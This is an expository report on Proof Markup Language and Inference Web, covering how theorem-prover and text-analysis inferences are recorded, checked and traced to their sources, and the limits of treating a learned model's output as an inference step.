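# Writing Machine-Learning Inferences as Formal Proofs: Proof Markup Language, Inference Web and the Abstraction of Justifications

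## Proofs, learned models and the need to justify an answer

A formal proof is a sequence of statements, each of which is either a starting assumption or follows from earlier statements by a stated rule. Theorem provers routinely produce such sequences, but machine-learning programs, whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples, usually produce only an output. In the early 2000s, researchers at Stanford University's Knowledge Systems Laboratory began Inference Web, a set of tools and registries for storing, browsing and shortening the justifications of answers from different systems. They also designed Proof Markup Language (PML), a shared format for those justifications. *Text Analysis as Formal Inference for the Purposes of Uniform Tracing* (Ferrucci, 2004), written at IBM, proposed using PML for statistical text analysis as well, so that one record could hold both a trained program's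 output and a theorem prover's steps, although it is harder to determine how much such a record explains than whether it can be written.

Suppose an analyst asks a system whether a man named Vance is in France. A statistical program has processed a newspaper report, marked "Vance" as a person and "Lyon" as a place, and linked the two as "located in". A theorem prover applies the rule that anyone in Lyon is in France, and the system answers yes. The rule is easy to check on a map. The claim about Vance is less certain, since the report may have been about a trip he cancelled or a company that shares his name. To judge whether the answer is justified, the analyst would want to see the sentence in the newspaper and know roughly how often the program gets such sentences wrong.

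The example is invented, but Ferrucci faced this difficulty while working on KANI, a system for intelligence analysts that Stanford, IBM and the research organisation Battelle were building together. KANI's theorem prover could explain its own inferences but not the assertions it started from, many of which came from text-analysis programs that left no comparable trace.

### The vocabulary of proof

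The prover's share of the answer takes three lines:

1. Vance is in Lyon.
2. If Vance is in Lyon, then Vance is in France.
3. Therefore, Vance is in France.

Lines 1 and 2 are the premises and line 3 is the conclusion. What connects them is a rule of inference called modus ponens: from "A" and "if A then B", conclude "B", whatever A and B happen to be. (The word "rule" causes some confusion here, because people also use it for if-then statements like line 2. Line 2 is a claim about geography and could be false. Modus ponens is a pattern for getting from some claims to another.)

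Pinheiro da Silva and McGuinness, in *Combinable Proof Fragments for the Web*, give the definitions that Inference Web is based on. A rule with n premises consists of n formulas S₁, …, Sₙ for the premises and one formula S for the conclusion. Filling in the variables yields an inference step, which is a single application of the rule. A rule with no premises is an axiom. The conclusion of one step can be a premise of the next, so steps can be chained into a derivation tree. This is a finite tree with a formula at every node. The final conclusion is at the root, and the premises that produced each derived formula are above it.

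The leaves of the tree have no premises above them. For Pinheiro da Silva and McGuinness, a leaf might be a statement from a published body of knowledge, an assumption the user has made, or a premise supplied with the query. In the example, lines 1 and 2 are the leaves, so the analyst can use the tree to find out why line 3 holds, but not why line 1 does.

A rule is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Modus ponens is sound, but running it backwards is not. From "Vance is in France" and "if Vance is in Lyon, then Vance is in France", it does not follow that he is in Lyon, since he may be in Marseille. A whole system of rules is complete if it can derive every statement that follows from the premises. A prover with sound but incomplete rules will not derive a wrong answer from true premises, but it will sometimes fail to answer a question that its premises settle.

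Neither property affects whether the premises are true. If Vance cancelled his trip and stayed in Geneva, line 3 is false even though the prover made no mistake. This report therefore uses a broader word than "proof", "justification", for the whole structure of steps that supports a conclusion, whether or not each step is logically valid. The Inference Web literature often calls this a "proof", which can make a record look more certain than its weakest step.

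### What a learned model is

Line 1 came from a learned model, which is a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the function on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right ones, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The developers then freeze the parameters, and the model becomes a fixed arithmetic procedure that takes an input and returns a label or a score.

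Suppose a toy model decides whether a capitalised word names a person by adding 2.1 if a title such as "Ms" or "Mr" comes before the word, adding 1.3 if "said" comes after it, subtracting 3.4 if "Ltd" comes after it, and subtracting 0.8 in every case. A positive total means "person". For "Mr Vance said" the total is 2.1 + 1.3 − 0.8 = 2.6, so the model labels Vance a person. Every step can be inspected, but nobody asserted the 2.1. Training produced that value because, given the other numbers, it kept errors on the training examples low, and a different set of features would have led to a different value.

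Here, at least, the inputs still have names. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current systems, the results of one round of additions and multiplications become the inputs of the next, and usually no one has a word for what an intermediate result stands for. So one can say that a multiplication, for example, produced a number, but not what was concluded at that point or on what grounds, whereas a step of modus ponens gives both.

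Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* that machine-learning models often output a single score or probability, which is useful as a sign of confidence but lacks context.

### Explanation by replaying the rules

Expert systems, an earlier generation of programs, could explain their answers. They encoded specialists' knowledge as if-then rules that a specialist could read. The best-known is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections and their treatment. A typical rule linked several findings about a patient to a hypothesis about the organism responsible, with a number for the strength of the evidence. A doctor could ask how MYCIN had reached a conclusion, and it would print the rules that had led there. A doctor could also ask why it was requesting a piece of information,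 and MYCIN would search for the rule that needed the information and the goal that rule served.

This took little extra work to provide, because the explanation replayed what the program had done anyway. The motive was partly practical. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued that experts and non-experts alike are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. Southwick's (1991) review of the field, *Explaining reasoning*, reported what seemed to be general agreement that a knowledge-based system has to explain its reasoning to be useful.

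Replay had weaknesses even where it worked. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* traced one of them to the rules. A rule that links a symptom to a diagnosis condenses a model of the disease, and only that model can support the rule. If the specialist knows the model but the program doesn't contain it, the program can show a doctor that it applied the rule but can't explain why anyone should believe the rule. Chari and colleagues add that the traces typically took no account of who was asking, and that large sets of hand-written rules were hard to scale and took a lot of human labour to maintain. Pinheiro da Silva and McGuinness concluded from this history that people's acceptance of a reasoning system depends critically on explanations, and that a deduction trace is an inadequate explanation.

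The method fails sooner with learned models. Replaying MYCIN's rules was informative because each rule was a claim that someone had made and someone else could dispute. A specialist can object, for example, that a rule ignores patients already on antibiotics. Nobody can dispute the number 2.1 in this way, and a complete replay of a neural network would be an enormous list of correct multiplications and additions.

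One response is to give up on replay and use a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after the output, without recording the steps that produced that output. The procedure might fit a simple linear model to the complicated model's behaviour and present the simple model's weights as the reasons.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model actually computed. A simpler model used as a stand-in can agree with the original on every case tested and still compute its answers differently. It is then an unfaithful explanation, however sensible it looks.

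### The Semantic Web and the aims of Inference Web

Inference Web instead recorded the steps as the systems performed them. It began with a worry about answers on the web, and machine learning was at first only a small part of it.

The Semantic Web was a programme, prominent from about 2001, for publishing data in a form that software could interpret as well as display. It identified things by web addresses, so that two sites could refer to the same wine, or the same rule of inference, without relying on a shared spelling. It also relied on ontologies, which are formal vocabularies that list a subject's classes and relations and state how they are connected, for example that a seafood course calls for a white wine. The Web Ontology Language, OWL, became the recommended language for writing ontologies. It is based on description logic, a family of logics for reasoning about classes and their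 members, so a program can derive consequences from an OWL ontology. When Inference Web began, OWL was so new that the first proofs used its predecessor, DAML+OIL.

When data comes with an ontology, a query can return an answer that no one wrote down. In *DAML Query*, McGuinness and Fikes (2003) noted that reasoners as well as look-up systems might answer a Semantic Web query, which makes the answers less transparent, and that the information might come from sources the user does not know. In the same year, McGuinness and Pinheiro da Silva wrote in *Infrastructure for Web Explanations* that the project's purpose was to make opaque query answers more transparent. They wrote that many users do not know which sources an application used, when someone last updated them, how reliable they were, or which parts of an answer it looked up and which it derived.

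Their demonstration was a program called the Wine Agent. A user picks a meal, say a spicy red meat course, and the agent recommends a full-bodied wine. If the user asks why, the agent shows a step of modus ponens like the one about Lyon. The user has said that the course is spicy red meat and, according to the ontology, such courses go with full-bodied wines, so the recommendation follows. But the user may also care who is behind the recommendation. McGuinness and Pinheiro da Silva mention that it could be a wine store trying to sell its inventory, or a wine writer. Most people would want to know which, even though the logic is the same in both cases.

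This kind of information is provenance, the record of where a premise came from. McGuinness and Pinheiro da Silva listed what it might have to include: the name of the source, its authors and date, whether a third party has certified it, how certain the author was, and whether the source is complete within its scope. Completeness matters because a name missing from a staff list shows that the person did not work there on a certain date only if the list covers every employee up to that date. For derived answers, they also wanted details such as the reasoner, the rules it applied, whether it was sound and complete, and any assumptions it made.

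They also separated the proof from the explanation. They thought a full trace might satisfy a logician but is usually inadequate for a typical user, so they defined an explanation as a trace transformed into something understandable. This reflects the lesson from expert systems, and it meant the tools had to store the long version and present a short one. The storage format is PML, which Pinheiro da Silva, McGuinness and Fikes describe in *A Proof Markup Language for Semantic Web Services* as a common language for justifications, for clients who receive a result from a web service they may never have dealt with before.

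The early evidence that Inference Web worked was thin. In 2003 two web agents used it, and both ran on the same Stanford theorem prover, for which the registry held nine primitive rules and 56 axioms. A year later McGuinness and Pinheiro (2004) counted four agents in *Explaining Answers from the Semantic Web*. This was enough to show that the system could be built. McGuinness and Pinheiro da Silva had written that they believed "the key to trust is understanding", but their 2003 paper contains no experiment on whether seeing a justification made people better at telling good answers from bad ones.

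Those first agents explained the work of a theorem prover, which is the easy case because a prover's steps already have names. The project had a wider aim, described on its page at RPI, the Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State: to trace any manipulation of information, "by sound deduction or by heuristic processes". A program that infers Vance's whereabouts from a newspaper sentence is clearly heuristic. Ferrucci saw no obstacle to tracing such programs. He observed that Inference Web does no reasoning of its own, and a framework for tracing inferences can record unsound ones too.

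## How Proof Markup Language records a justification

PML can record both sound and unsound inferences because, for each one, it stores only a conclusion, the statements it came from, and the rule and program that connected them. This information only partly helps a reader judge whether the inference is good.

### Node sets and inference steps

Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues built the format from two structures. A node set is the record of one conclusion together with every inference step that justifies it. An inference step is one application of a rule by a named engine, leading from antecedents to the conclusion. ("Engine" is a broad word here. It covers theorem provers, but also search engines and programs that extract facts from text.)

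A node set has exactly one conclusion and a web address that serves as its unique name. It also specifies the language of the conclusion, which may be English or a formal notation such as KIF (Knowledge Interchange Format), which programs use to exchange logical statements. A node set can have any number of inference steps. It is called a set because it can combine nodes that share a conclusion. If three proof trees each contain a node with the conclusion "Vance is in France", PML can gather the three nodes into one node set with three inference steps.

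A node set can also have no steps, in which case it is an unproven goal. JTP, the Stanford theorem prover behind the first Inference Web agents, uses such node sets as queries. It consists of many specialised reasoners that pass work to one another. Suppose JTP has the fact Q(a, b) and the general statement that P(x, z) holds whenever Q(x, y) and R(y, z) do, and a user asks for a pair that satisfies P. One reasoner can return a node set whose single step has three antecedents: the general statement, the fact Q(a, b), and R(b, z). JTP already has the first two. The third is a node set with no steps, so JTP sends it to another reasoner that may be able to prove it. Queries, partial proofs and finished proofs therefore all have the same format.

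An inference step has seven fields. The clearest way to see what they hold is to fill them in.

### The TonysSpecialty proof

The example that Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues published comes from the Wine Agent. A restaurant serves a dish called TonysSpecialty, and before the agent can suggest a wine, it has to find out what kind of food the dish is. JTP concludes that it is seafood. Without its web addresses, the conclusion in the final node set reads "(type TonysSpecialty ?x)", where the question mark is KIF's sign for a variable. The node set has one inference step:

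| Field | How many a step may have | In the TonysSpecialty record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | Exactly one | Generalised modus ponens |
| Antecedents | Any number, in order | Two node sets |
| Variable bindings | Any number | ?x stands for SEAFOOD |
| Discharged assumptions | Any number | None |
| Sources | Any number | None |
| Engine | Exactly one | JTP |
| Timestamp | Exactly one | Missing |

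The first antecedent is that crab is a subclass of seafood, so anything that is crab is also seafood. The second is a conditional: if crab is a subclass of ?x, then TonysSpecialty is of type ?x. With SEAFOOD in place of ?x, the first antecedent matches the condition in the second, and modus ponens gives "TonysSpecialty is of type seafood". ("Generalised" means that the rule includes the substitution.)

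Each antecedent is itself a node set with its own file and web address, so a reader who doubts one can follow its address to see what supports it. The conditional, for instance, presumably rests on a statement that the dish is crab. Because the files are separate, one organisation can also publish a node set that cites another's as an antecedent. But inference steps have no addresses of their own, so a critic who accepts one justification of a conclusion and rejects another has to link to the node set that contains both.

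The step in this example has no timestamp, at least as printed, although every step is supposed to have one. A bigger problem is that the answer appears only in the binding, so a program that reads only the conclusion can determine that TonysSpecialty has some type, but not which one. And if a second step in the same node set bound ?x to CRAB, the node set would contain justifications for two different answers. The later text of PML 3 removes this problem by defining the conclusion as the expression after substitution.

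### One node set, many proofs

A node set can have several inference steps, and each antecedent of each step can have several more, so PML usually stores a graph of alternatives. Anyone who wants a single proof has to extract it from the graph.

For this purpose Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues define a proof as a sequence of proof steps. Each proof step has a conclusion, a justification for it, and a set of assumptions that the step discharges. One proof is a subproof of another if its steps all occur in the other in the same order. Then, for any node set N, a sequence P is a "proof from N" if and only if:

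1. the last step of P has the same conclusion as N;
2. the justification of that last step is one of N's inference steps, S; and
3. for each antecedent of S, exactly one proof from that antecedent is a subproof of P.

To extract a proof, the reader picks one step at the root, then one for each of that step's antecedents, and so on until no antecedents are left.

The definition also fixes how many proofs a node set holds, provided that no node set occurs in two places in the graph and one ignores differences in the order of the steps. Write p(N) for the number of proofs from N. For a single step, the choices for the different antecedents are independent, so the numbers multiply. Different steps are alternatives, so their totals add up:

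p(N) = sum, over the steps S of N, of the product of p(A) over the antecedents A of S.

A step without antecedents counts as one proof. A node set without steps has no proofs, so the product for any step that uses it as an antecedent is zero, which is correct because the argument is incomplete.

Suppose the node set for "Vance is in France" has two inference steps. The first uses modus ponens, with the antecedents "Vance is in Lyon" and "if Vance is in Lyon, then Vance is in France". The first antecedent has two inference steps, one for each newspaper that independently reported it, and the second has three, one for each atlas that supports it. The second step for "Vance is in France" is a statement from the French embassy that he is in the country. The node set then holds 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 proofs.

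The seven proofs provide less support than their number suggests, because they recombine just six statements, and six of the seven depend on a newspaper being right about Lyon. The count also depends on how the software records sources. An inference step may list several sources, so the analyst's software could have entered both newspapers in one step, which would give 1 × 3 + 1 = 4 proofs from the same evidence. The number of proofs measures how compactly the format can represent them. For example, a step with ten antecedents, each with two alternative justifications, yields 1,024 proofs from eleven node sets.

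The formula can overcount proofs when node sets are shared. Suppose both antecedents of a step depend on the statement that the newspaper's Vance is the banker of that name, and this statement has two justifications. Multiplying gives 2 × 2 = 4 proofs, but there are only two. A proof that used one justification for the first antecedent and the other for the second would contain two complete proofs of whichever antecedent came later, and the third condition allows exactly one. An extraction program therefore has to record which justification it chose first and reuse it.

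### When a step is well-formed

A reader who has extracted a proof will want to know whether its steps are in order. An inference step is well-formed if it meets four conditions:

1. The conclusion of its node set is an instance of the conclusion pattern in its rule.
2. Its premises, once the bindings have replaced the variables, are instances of the rule's premise patterns.
3. It has as many premises as the rule has premise patterns.
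4. If the rule is direct assertion, the step has at least one source. Otherwise it has none.

The TonysSpecialty step passes, but the backwards step from "Vance is in France" to "Vance is in Lyon" would fail if its stated rule were modus ponens.

However, none of the four conditions requires a step to be sound. The developers of an engine register the rules it uses, and they could register the backwards pattern as a rule under an accurate name, such as "guess the cause from the effect". The same step would then be well-formed. This is probably deliberate, since it is hard to see how a format for recording heuristic programs could work without allowing unsound rules.

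The conditions also assume that the rule has patterns to compare the step with, and not every rule can be written that way. Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues divide the rules that engines implement into declarative rules and method rules. A checker can test the conditions of a declarative rule, such as modus ponens, by looking at the written form of the premises and the conclusion. Method rules have conditions that cannot be completely specified in terms of the conclusion's node set, the inference step and the premises' node sets. Their example of a method rule is procedural attachment, in which a reasoner calls an ordinary program to solve part of a problem.

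Suppose a reasoner needs the distance between two cities and calls a route planner, which returns 470 kilometres. The premises name the cities and the conclusion gives the distance, but no pattern connects the names to the number. To check the step, a checker must run the planner again or find the distance another way. Under PML 3, the conclusion of such a method rule must be a valid output of the method when it uses those premises. A program that extracts facts from text looks much more like the route planner than like modus ponens, and the first version of PML left the checking of method rules for future work.

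(A rule can also stand for a fixed pattern of smaller steps. PML calls these derived rules, and Inference Web uses them to shorten proofs.)

Three special rules cover conclusions that no registered rule produced:

- *Assumption* marks a statement that the engine has supposed for the sake of argument. To prove "if Vance is in Lyon, then Vance is in France", a prover can assume that he is in Lyon, derive that he is in France, and then conclude the conditional. The last step discharges the assumption, and the "discharged assumptions" field records this. If a proof contains an assumption that no later step discharges, the proof is conditional on it.
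- *Direct assertion* marks a statement that the engine took from a source without deriving it. This is the only rule whose steps may name sources, and they must name at least one.
- *Unregistered rule* marks a conclusion that came from some rule nobody has identified. Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues describe the result as "proofs-like structures".

The third of these is the most permissive. An unidentified rule has no patterns, so there is nothing to test under the first three conditions. An engine that used it for every step would record which statements led to which others, but the reader would have to take each transition on trust.

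Direct assertion matters more in practice, because the leaves of most proofs use it. A direct assertion only has to name a source to be well-formed. If the newspaper printed a false report, or the program misread a true one, the step is still well-formed, and so is everything that follows from it. Well-formedness also doesn't show whether the engine performed the step as written or recorded a tidier one afterwards. It does show that the written step fits the rule it cites, which can expose a faulty prover but is little help in judging whether a newspaper report is true.

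### Sources and the registry

The reader has to turn to provenance for that judgment. A direct assertion with a named source links to that source's entry in IWBase, Inference Web's registry. IWBase is a network of repositories that store each entry both as an OWL file and as rows in a database. Sources include people, teams, organisations, publications, ontologies and inference engines. Rules and languages also have entries.

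Every entry has a web address, a short name, the team that submitted it, and the dates of the first and most recent submission. It may also include a link to a web page and a description in English. Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues suggest that most people who meet modus ponens in a proof would get more from an English description than from its formal pattern. Some kinds of entry have further fields. An ontology's entry, for instance, can list its creators, version and last update. (The submission dates are easy to misread. They show when a team filed the entry, and the source itself may be much older.)

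The links run from the conclusion back to the sources, so a program can start at a node set, follow every antecedent of every step, and list the sources it finds. For Vance, it would list the two newspapers, the three atlases and the embassy. The list covers every possible proof from the node set, so it may include sources that the proof on the screen doesn't use. Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues report that users and reviewers consistently wanted an easy way to see these underlying statements, though they give no figures. They think some users would want nothing more, and might be satisfied to learn that a conclusion relied on exactly two knowledge bases, both updated in the past week and both endorsed by a body that verifies them.

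Pinheiro da Silva, Del Rio and colleagues (2008) acknowledged in *User Interfaces for Portable Proofs* that users could find a registry entry only by browsing through the types, and that no service could find provenance records published elsewhere on the web. They therefore built a search engine, IWSearch. Their test case was SNARK, a theorem prover by Mark Stickel of SRI International. A search for its name could return several entries because different provers shared the name, because one prover had several versions, or because several people had described the same version. Two proofs that cite the same entry's web address refer to the same prover, but two people can still create separate entries for one prover, and somebody then has to read both to decide whether they match.

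### From PML 2 to PML 3

The first version of PML appeared in a Stanford technical report, which Cover Pages (2004) announced that January. By 2007 many kinds of system were using the format. *PML 2* (McGuinness and Pinheiro, 2007) lists machine-learning components among them, along with theorem provers, text analytics and web services. Because of this variety, PML's designers split it into three modules so that a project could adopt one without maintaining the others. The provenance module describes sources, engines and other things a system used. The justification module contains node sets and inference steps. The trust module, which was new, records how far a particular person or program believes a piece of information or trusts a source, for example as a number from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral.

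The trust number is specific to whoever holds the belief. If the analyst gives a newspaper 0.8 and her colleague gives it 0.3, PML can store both, and neither number affects whether a step is well-formed.

The largest published trial of the format used proofs from elsewhere. The TSTP library (Thousands of Solutions from Theorem Provers) held the results of running 43 provers and variants on 11,279 standard problems. In 2008 Pinheiro da Silva, Sutcliffe and colleagues, in *Presenting TSTP Proofs with Inference Web Tools*, described a program that translates these proofs into PML 2. One of the problems is a puzzle about who killed Aunt Agatha, and a step in one prover's solution goes like this:

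- Nobody who kills someone is richer than the victim.
- The butler hates everyone who is not richer than Agatha.
- Therefore, the butler hates anyone who killed Agatha.

The translator turns the third line into a node set. It copies the formula into the conclusion and links the first two lines as antecedents. It takes the rule's name from the prover's record of the inference, and the prover's name and the date from the top of the file. Leaves that the library marks as axioms become direct assertions, and those it marks as assumptions become assumptions. Proof Markup Language fits these proofs closely, perhaps because it began with theorem provers.

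PML still has no place for some information, such as the original record's note that the step about the butler used the theory of equality. More importantly, PML stores each formula as a string of text. Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues observe that Inference Web cannot convert a formula from one logical language to another, so translating PML back into the library's format is easy only because each node set also contains a copy of the original line. Anyone who wants to check the first two conditions of well-formedness therefore needs a separate program that can parse the formula's language. *User Interfaces for Portable Proofs* presents this as a trade-off between PML and OMDoc, a markup language for mathematical documents that prescribes how to write a conclusion as a formal sentence. It concedes that OMDoc should handle conclusions better, while PML can also record informal proofs and proofs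 with gaps.

The collection didn't make much use of node sets either. Each node set held a single inference step from a single prover, and merging different provers' proofs of the same problem was planned for later. Users benefited mainly from the presentation. They could search the proofs, display one as a graph, and click on a step to find out about the prover and the rule.

*Inference Web in Action* (VideoLectures, 2008) acknowledges that the PML specification had grown significantly since it began in 2002, and explains how to use PML in a lightweight way.

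By version 3, the "P" in PML stood for "Provenance" instead of "Proof". PML 3 was an attempt to fit the format into PROV, a common vocabulary for provenance developed by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). *PROV-O*, the OWL version of PROV, is intended for exchanging provenance between systems, and other vocabularies can specialise it. It became a W3C recommendation on 30 April 2013 (W3C, 2013). In *Provenance Markup Language (PML 3.0)*, Lebo, McCusker and colleagues describe their ontology as an extension of PROV-O "with the best parts of PML 2.0".

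The main link between the two is the antecedent. PROV describes activities that use some things and generate others, and it can separately state that one thing derives from another. An activity may use many things that are not premises. For example, a program that reads a newspaper report also reads its own settings file, which is not evidence about Vance. Lebo and colleagues therefore define an antecedent as something that an activity uses and that its results derive from. They hoped this would let people analyse ordinary PROV records as logicians analyse proofs. Declarative and method rules remain, under the names "declarative plan" and "procedural plan", and TonysSpecialty remains as the example of a query.

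PML 3 looks unfinished. The ontology still contains its authors' working notes, including a question about which of two library-catalogue terms they mean, and its GitHub repository, *timrdf/pml*, lists no published packages. The older version is still listed in LovPortal, a catalogue of web vocabularies. Its entry, *PML2 provenance ontology (PMLP)* (2015), gives February 2025 as the date of the latest submission but shows no views. RPI's *Inference Web* page still presents PML and the tools for browsing and abstracting it. None of this is evidence that anyone is producing new PML proofs, and later projects have come to build on PROV, which is more general than PML and less oriented towards logic.

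### Types of explanation

One such project is *Explanation Ontology*, by Chari, Seneviratne, McGuinness and colleagues at RPI and IBM, whose journal version appeared in 2024. It starts from the person who asks for an explanation. The ontology connects an explanation to the user's question, the system's recommendation, and the knowledge and methods behind it. It reuses PROV-O, and Tetherless World's documentation site for the ontology doesn't list PML among the vocabularies it draws on.

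The ontology defines fifteen types of explanation and gives sufficient conditions for each. A contrastive explanation, for instance, explains why the system recommended one thing rather than another, and needs both the facts behind the recommendation and those that would have led to the alternative. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened with different inputs, and a case-based one points to a similar earlier case. Because the conditions are written in OWL, a reasoner can sort explanations into types automatically.

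A PML proof would belong to the trace-based type, which requires a record of the sequence of steps the system took to reach a particular recommendation. The kind of explanation that was Inference Web's whole subject is now one of fifteen types. Chari and colleagues justify the wider range partly by their studies with physicians, who preferred a mix of interactive explanations in response to their questions over a model's explanations alone.

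Chari and colleagues tried the ontology on five cases: recommending food, retaining employees, analysing a health survey, predicting medical costs and approving credit. The reasoner found contextual, contrastive, case-based, data and rationale explanations, but no trace-based ones. The employee case comes nearest to a trace-based explanation, since a rationale explanation is supposed to give the reasons that led to a decision. But the method behind it learns from rules that experts have attached to some employees and predicts which rules apply to the rest, so the reason given for a new employee is itself the output of a learned model. The ontology was evaluated by whether it could answer a designer's questions and how much of the five cases it could describe, so the evaluation doesn't show whether the explanations helped anyone judge a recommendation.

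## Treating a learned component's output as an inference step

Developers seldom write text-analysis programs as axioms and rules. Some build grammars by hand, and others train statistical models on examples. Ferrucci could treat both kinds of program as sources of inferences because he described each one only by its inputs and outputs.

### Ferrucci's proposal

The programs ran on UIMA (Unstructured Information Management Architecture), IBM's framework for building text-analysis systems from modules called analysis engines. An engine reads a document and adds annotations, which are labels on stretches of text. One engine might mark "Vance" as a person, and another might link that annotation to the one for "Lyon". UIMA requires developers to declare each engine's inputs and outputs using a shared list of types, such as Person and Place. Every engine has the same interface, so developers can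 combine several small engines into a larger one.

Ferrucci proposed treating each run of an engine as the application of a rule. The premises are the text and any annotations already on it, and the conclusion is the new annotation. If an engine consists of smaller engines, a reader can expand its step to see the steps of the smaller ones, and continue down to the raw text. Ferrucci compared this to tracing a proof from its conclusion back to the facts it starts from.

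He deliberately left out how an engine arrives at a label. He wanted to record just enough of the data flow for a person to understand what had happened. This makes the method very general: a team can replace a hand-written grammar with a trained classifier and keep the same form of record, because both take text and return annotations. The cost is that a reader can find out which program labelled "Vance" a person, and from which sentence, but not why it did so. (Opening the engine to record its arithmetic is a separate undertaking.)

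Ferrucci's four-page report described no working implementation. He wrote that the approach still needed a classification of annotations as types of inference and a way to write each type in PML.

### From a sentence to a theorem prover

In *Encoding Extraction as Inferences*, Murdock, Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues (2005) classified text-analysis processes into nine types of inference. Six work on the text, and three map the results to an ontology. They described the processes by what they require and produce, which made them resemble inference rules, and built a system that recorded a run as a graph of inferences people could browse.

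An example in Ferrucci, Murdock and Welty (2006), in *Overview of Component Services for Knowledge Integration in UIMA (a.k.a. SUKI)*, shows why a single fact needs so many kinds of step. One passage states that Fred Center is the CEO of Center Micros. Another mentions "Mr. Center, the top executive at Center Micros". The system processes them roughly as follows:

1. An entity annotator labels "Fred Center" a person and "Center Micros" a company.
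2. A relation annotator labels the whole first passage CeoOf, and links this label to the annotations for the man and the company.
3. A coreference resolver, which is a program that works out which mentions refer to the same thing, concludes that "Fred Center", "Mr. Center" and "CEO of Center Micros" are one individual. It also concludes that the CeoOf annotations on the two passages describe one relationship.
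4. A mapping program translates the individuals and the relationship into the terms of a formal ontology. Something of type Company in the text-analysis system, for instance, becomes a member of the class Business.

The result is a statement that a theorem prover can use. Suppose the ontology also contained a rule, not in the published example, that the CEO of a business manages it. The prover could then apply modus ponens and derive that Fred Center manages Center Micros. An analyst who doubted this conclusion could trace it back through the prover's step, the mapping, the coreference and the annotations to the words in the document.

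Ferrucci and colleagues keep annotations separate from individuals. An annotation is about some words, and an individual is whoever the words refer to. This separation is useful because coreference resolution can fail even when every other step is correct. Suppose another document mentions an "F. W. Center" who was convicted of fraud, and the resolver wrongly merges him with Fred Center. Both documents may be accurate, and the annotators may have labelled every word correctly, but the system will report that the CEO of Center Micros has a conviction. If the record linked the documents directly to the conclusion, the analyst would see two true reports and might well accept the result. If the record lists the merger as its own step, she can ask whether the two men are the same.

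The mapping step is needed because the text-analysis programs and the ontology represent information differently. Murdock and Welty (2006), in *Obtaining Formal Knowledge from Informal Text Analysis*, explain that text-analysis programs use small, loose vocabularies, rarely with more than a few dozen terms, because each new term needs training data or patterns for recognising it. Some terms have direct counterparts in the ontology and can be mapped with a table. Dates were among the hardest to map. The text programs stored a whole date as one string, while the ontology had separate properties for the year, month and day, and distinguished an interval of time from a description of that interval. The mapper for KANI combined five general-purpose modules with four that the developers wrote specially. Any of these modules could introduce errors, which is a good reason to record their work as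 inferences too.

The system could return these records in PML, so that a program reasoning over the extracted facts could join its own steps to the extraction steps in a single trace. The system's database stored identifiers for the documents and engines, and relied on an outside repository such as Inference Web for details, including who wrote an engine and what it was supposed to do. Ferrucci and colleagues refer readers to *Explaining Conclusions from Diverse Knowledge Sources* (Murdock, McGuinness and colleagues, 2006) for the resulting explanations.

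The largest collection that Murdock and Welty report was about 75 megabytes of text, and the system extracted about two million statements from it. Extraction and indexing took about 38 hours, and mapping took another two. That is about one statement for every 37 characters, which is too many for anyone to read all the justifications, so an analyst would look one up when an answer seemed odd. The system could handle a moderately large collection, but Murdock and Welty don't report how many of the statements were true.

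### Claims about the model and claims about the world

When the entity annotator processes the first passage, a log can record that it returned the label Person for the words "Fred Center". This is a claim about the model, of the form "this model gives output *y* on input *x*". It is true as long as the program ran as logged, even if Fred Center is a conference venue.

The conclusion of the extraction step is different. It is that the words name a person, which is a claim about the world: it has the form "*y* is true of the case", and the model can get it wrong. Every extraction step in the example asserts a claim of this kind on the strength of a claim about the model. Written out in full, the reasoning would be:

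1. The annotator returned Person for "Fred Center" in this passage.
2. If the annotator returns Person for some words, those words name a person.
3. Therefore, "Fred Center" names a person.

This step is sound because it is modus ponens, but line 2 is false as a general statement because every annotator makes mistakes. Ferrucci's encoding has no line 2 and goes from the text to the annotation by an unsound rule. Both versions contain the same doubt, which is about a premise in the first and about a rule in Ferrucci's. Writing out line 2 lets a reader see exactly what she would have to believe, but a program that checks only whether steps are sound would accept the whole argument.

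Changing line 2 to "If the annotator returns Person for some words, those words name a person in 92% of cases" would make it true, but line 3 would no longer follow. We could conclude at most that "Fred Center" probably names a person, and only if the passage is similar to those used to measure the 92%. An annotator tested on newspapers may do much worse on intercepted emails, where names often lack capitals and titles.

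The document itself may also be wrong or out of date, like a report of the trip that Vance cancelled. An extraction step can then represent the text correctly and still pass a false statement to the theorem prover.

### Whether a reader can judge the step

Neither Ferrucci nor Murdock sets out a formal argument for treating a learned component as a rule, but the case for doing so seems to need three premises:

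- The component has declared inputs and outputs.
- Its behaviour is regular enough to name as a rule.
- A reader who sees the rule can judge the step.

Ferrucci and colleagues give a good test case. Suppose one program identifies "Ronald Reagan" in a document as a person, and another concludes that an aircraft is located inside that person. The original text referred to Ronald Reagan National Airport.

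UIMA guarantees that inputs and outputs have declarations, but these did not prevent the mistake. Person is a permitted label for a name, so the wrong annotation fits the declaration as well as the right one would have. The declarations can also omit information a reader needs. To save memory on large collections, one of IBM's coreference tables kept only a fixed number of individuals available for matching and dropped those that had changed least recently or least often. Whether the system merged two mentions of Fred Center could therefore depend on how many other people it encountered between them. A record that gave the two passages as the premises of the merger would leave this out, and an analyst who found the mentions unmerged could read both passages without finding the cause.

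Regularity is easier to defend, because a trained model normally returns the same label for the same input and in that sense follows a rule. But "entity recognition" names a task, and unlike modus ponens, it does not fix the conclusion once the premises are given. Two annotators can process the same sentence about Reagan, and one can label "Reagan" a person while the other labels it an airport, even though both have applied entity recognition. The rule and the premises therefore determine the conclusion only when the exact version of the engine is also specified.

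Entity recognition is thus a method rule, and the obvious way to check such a step is to run the program again. For the sentence about the aircraft, the program would presumably return Person again, so the check would succeed but confirm only the claim about the model. A second, independent annotator would better test the claim about the world, though two annotators trained on similar examples may well make the same mistake.

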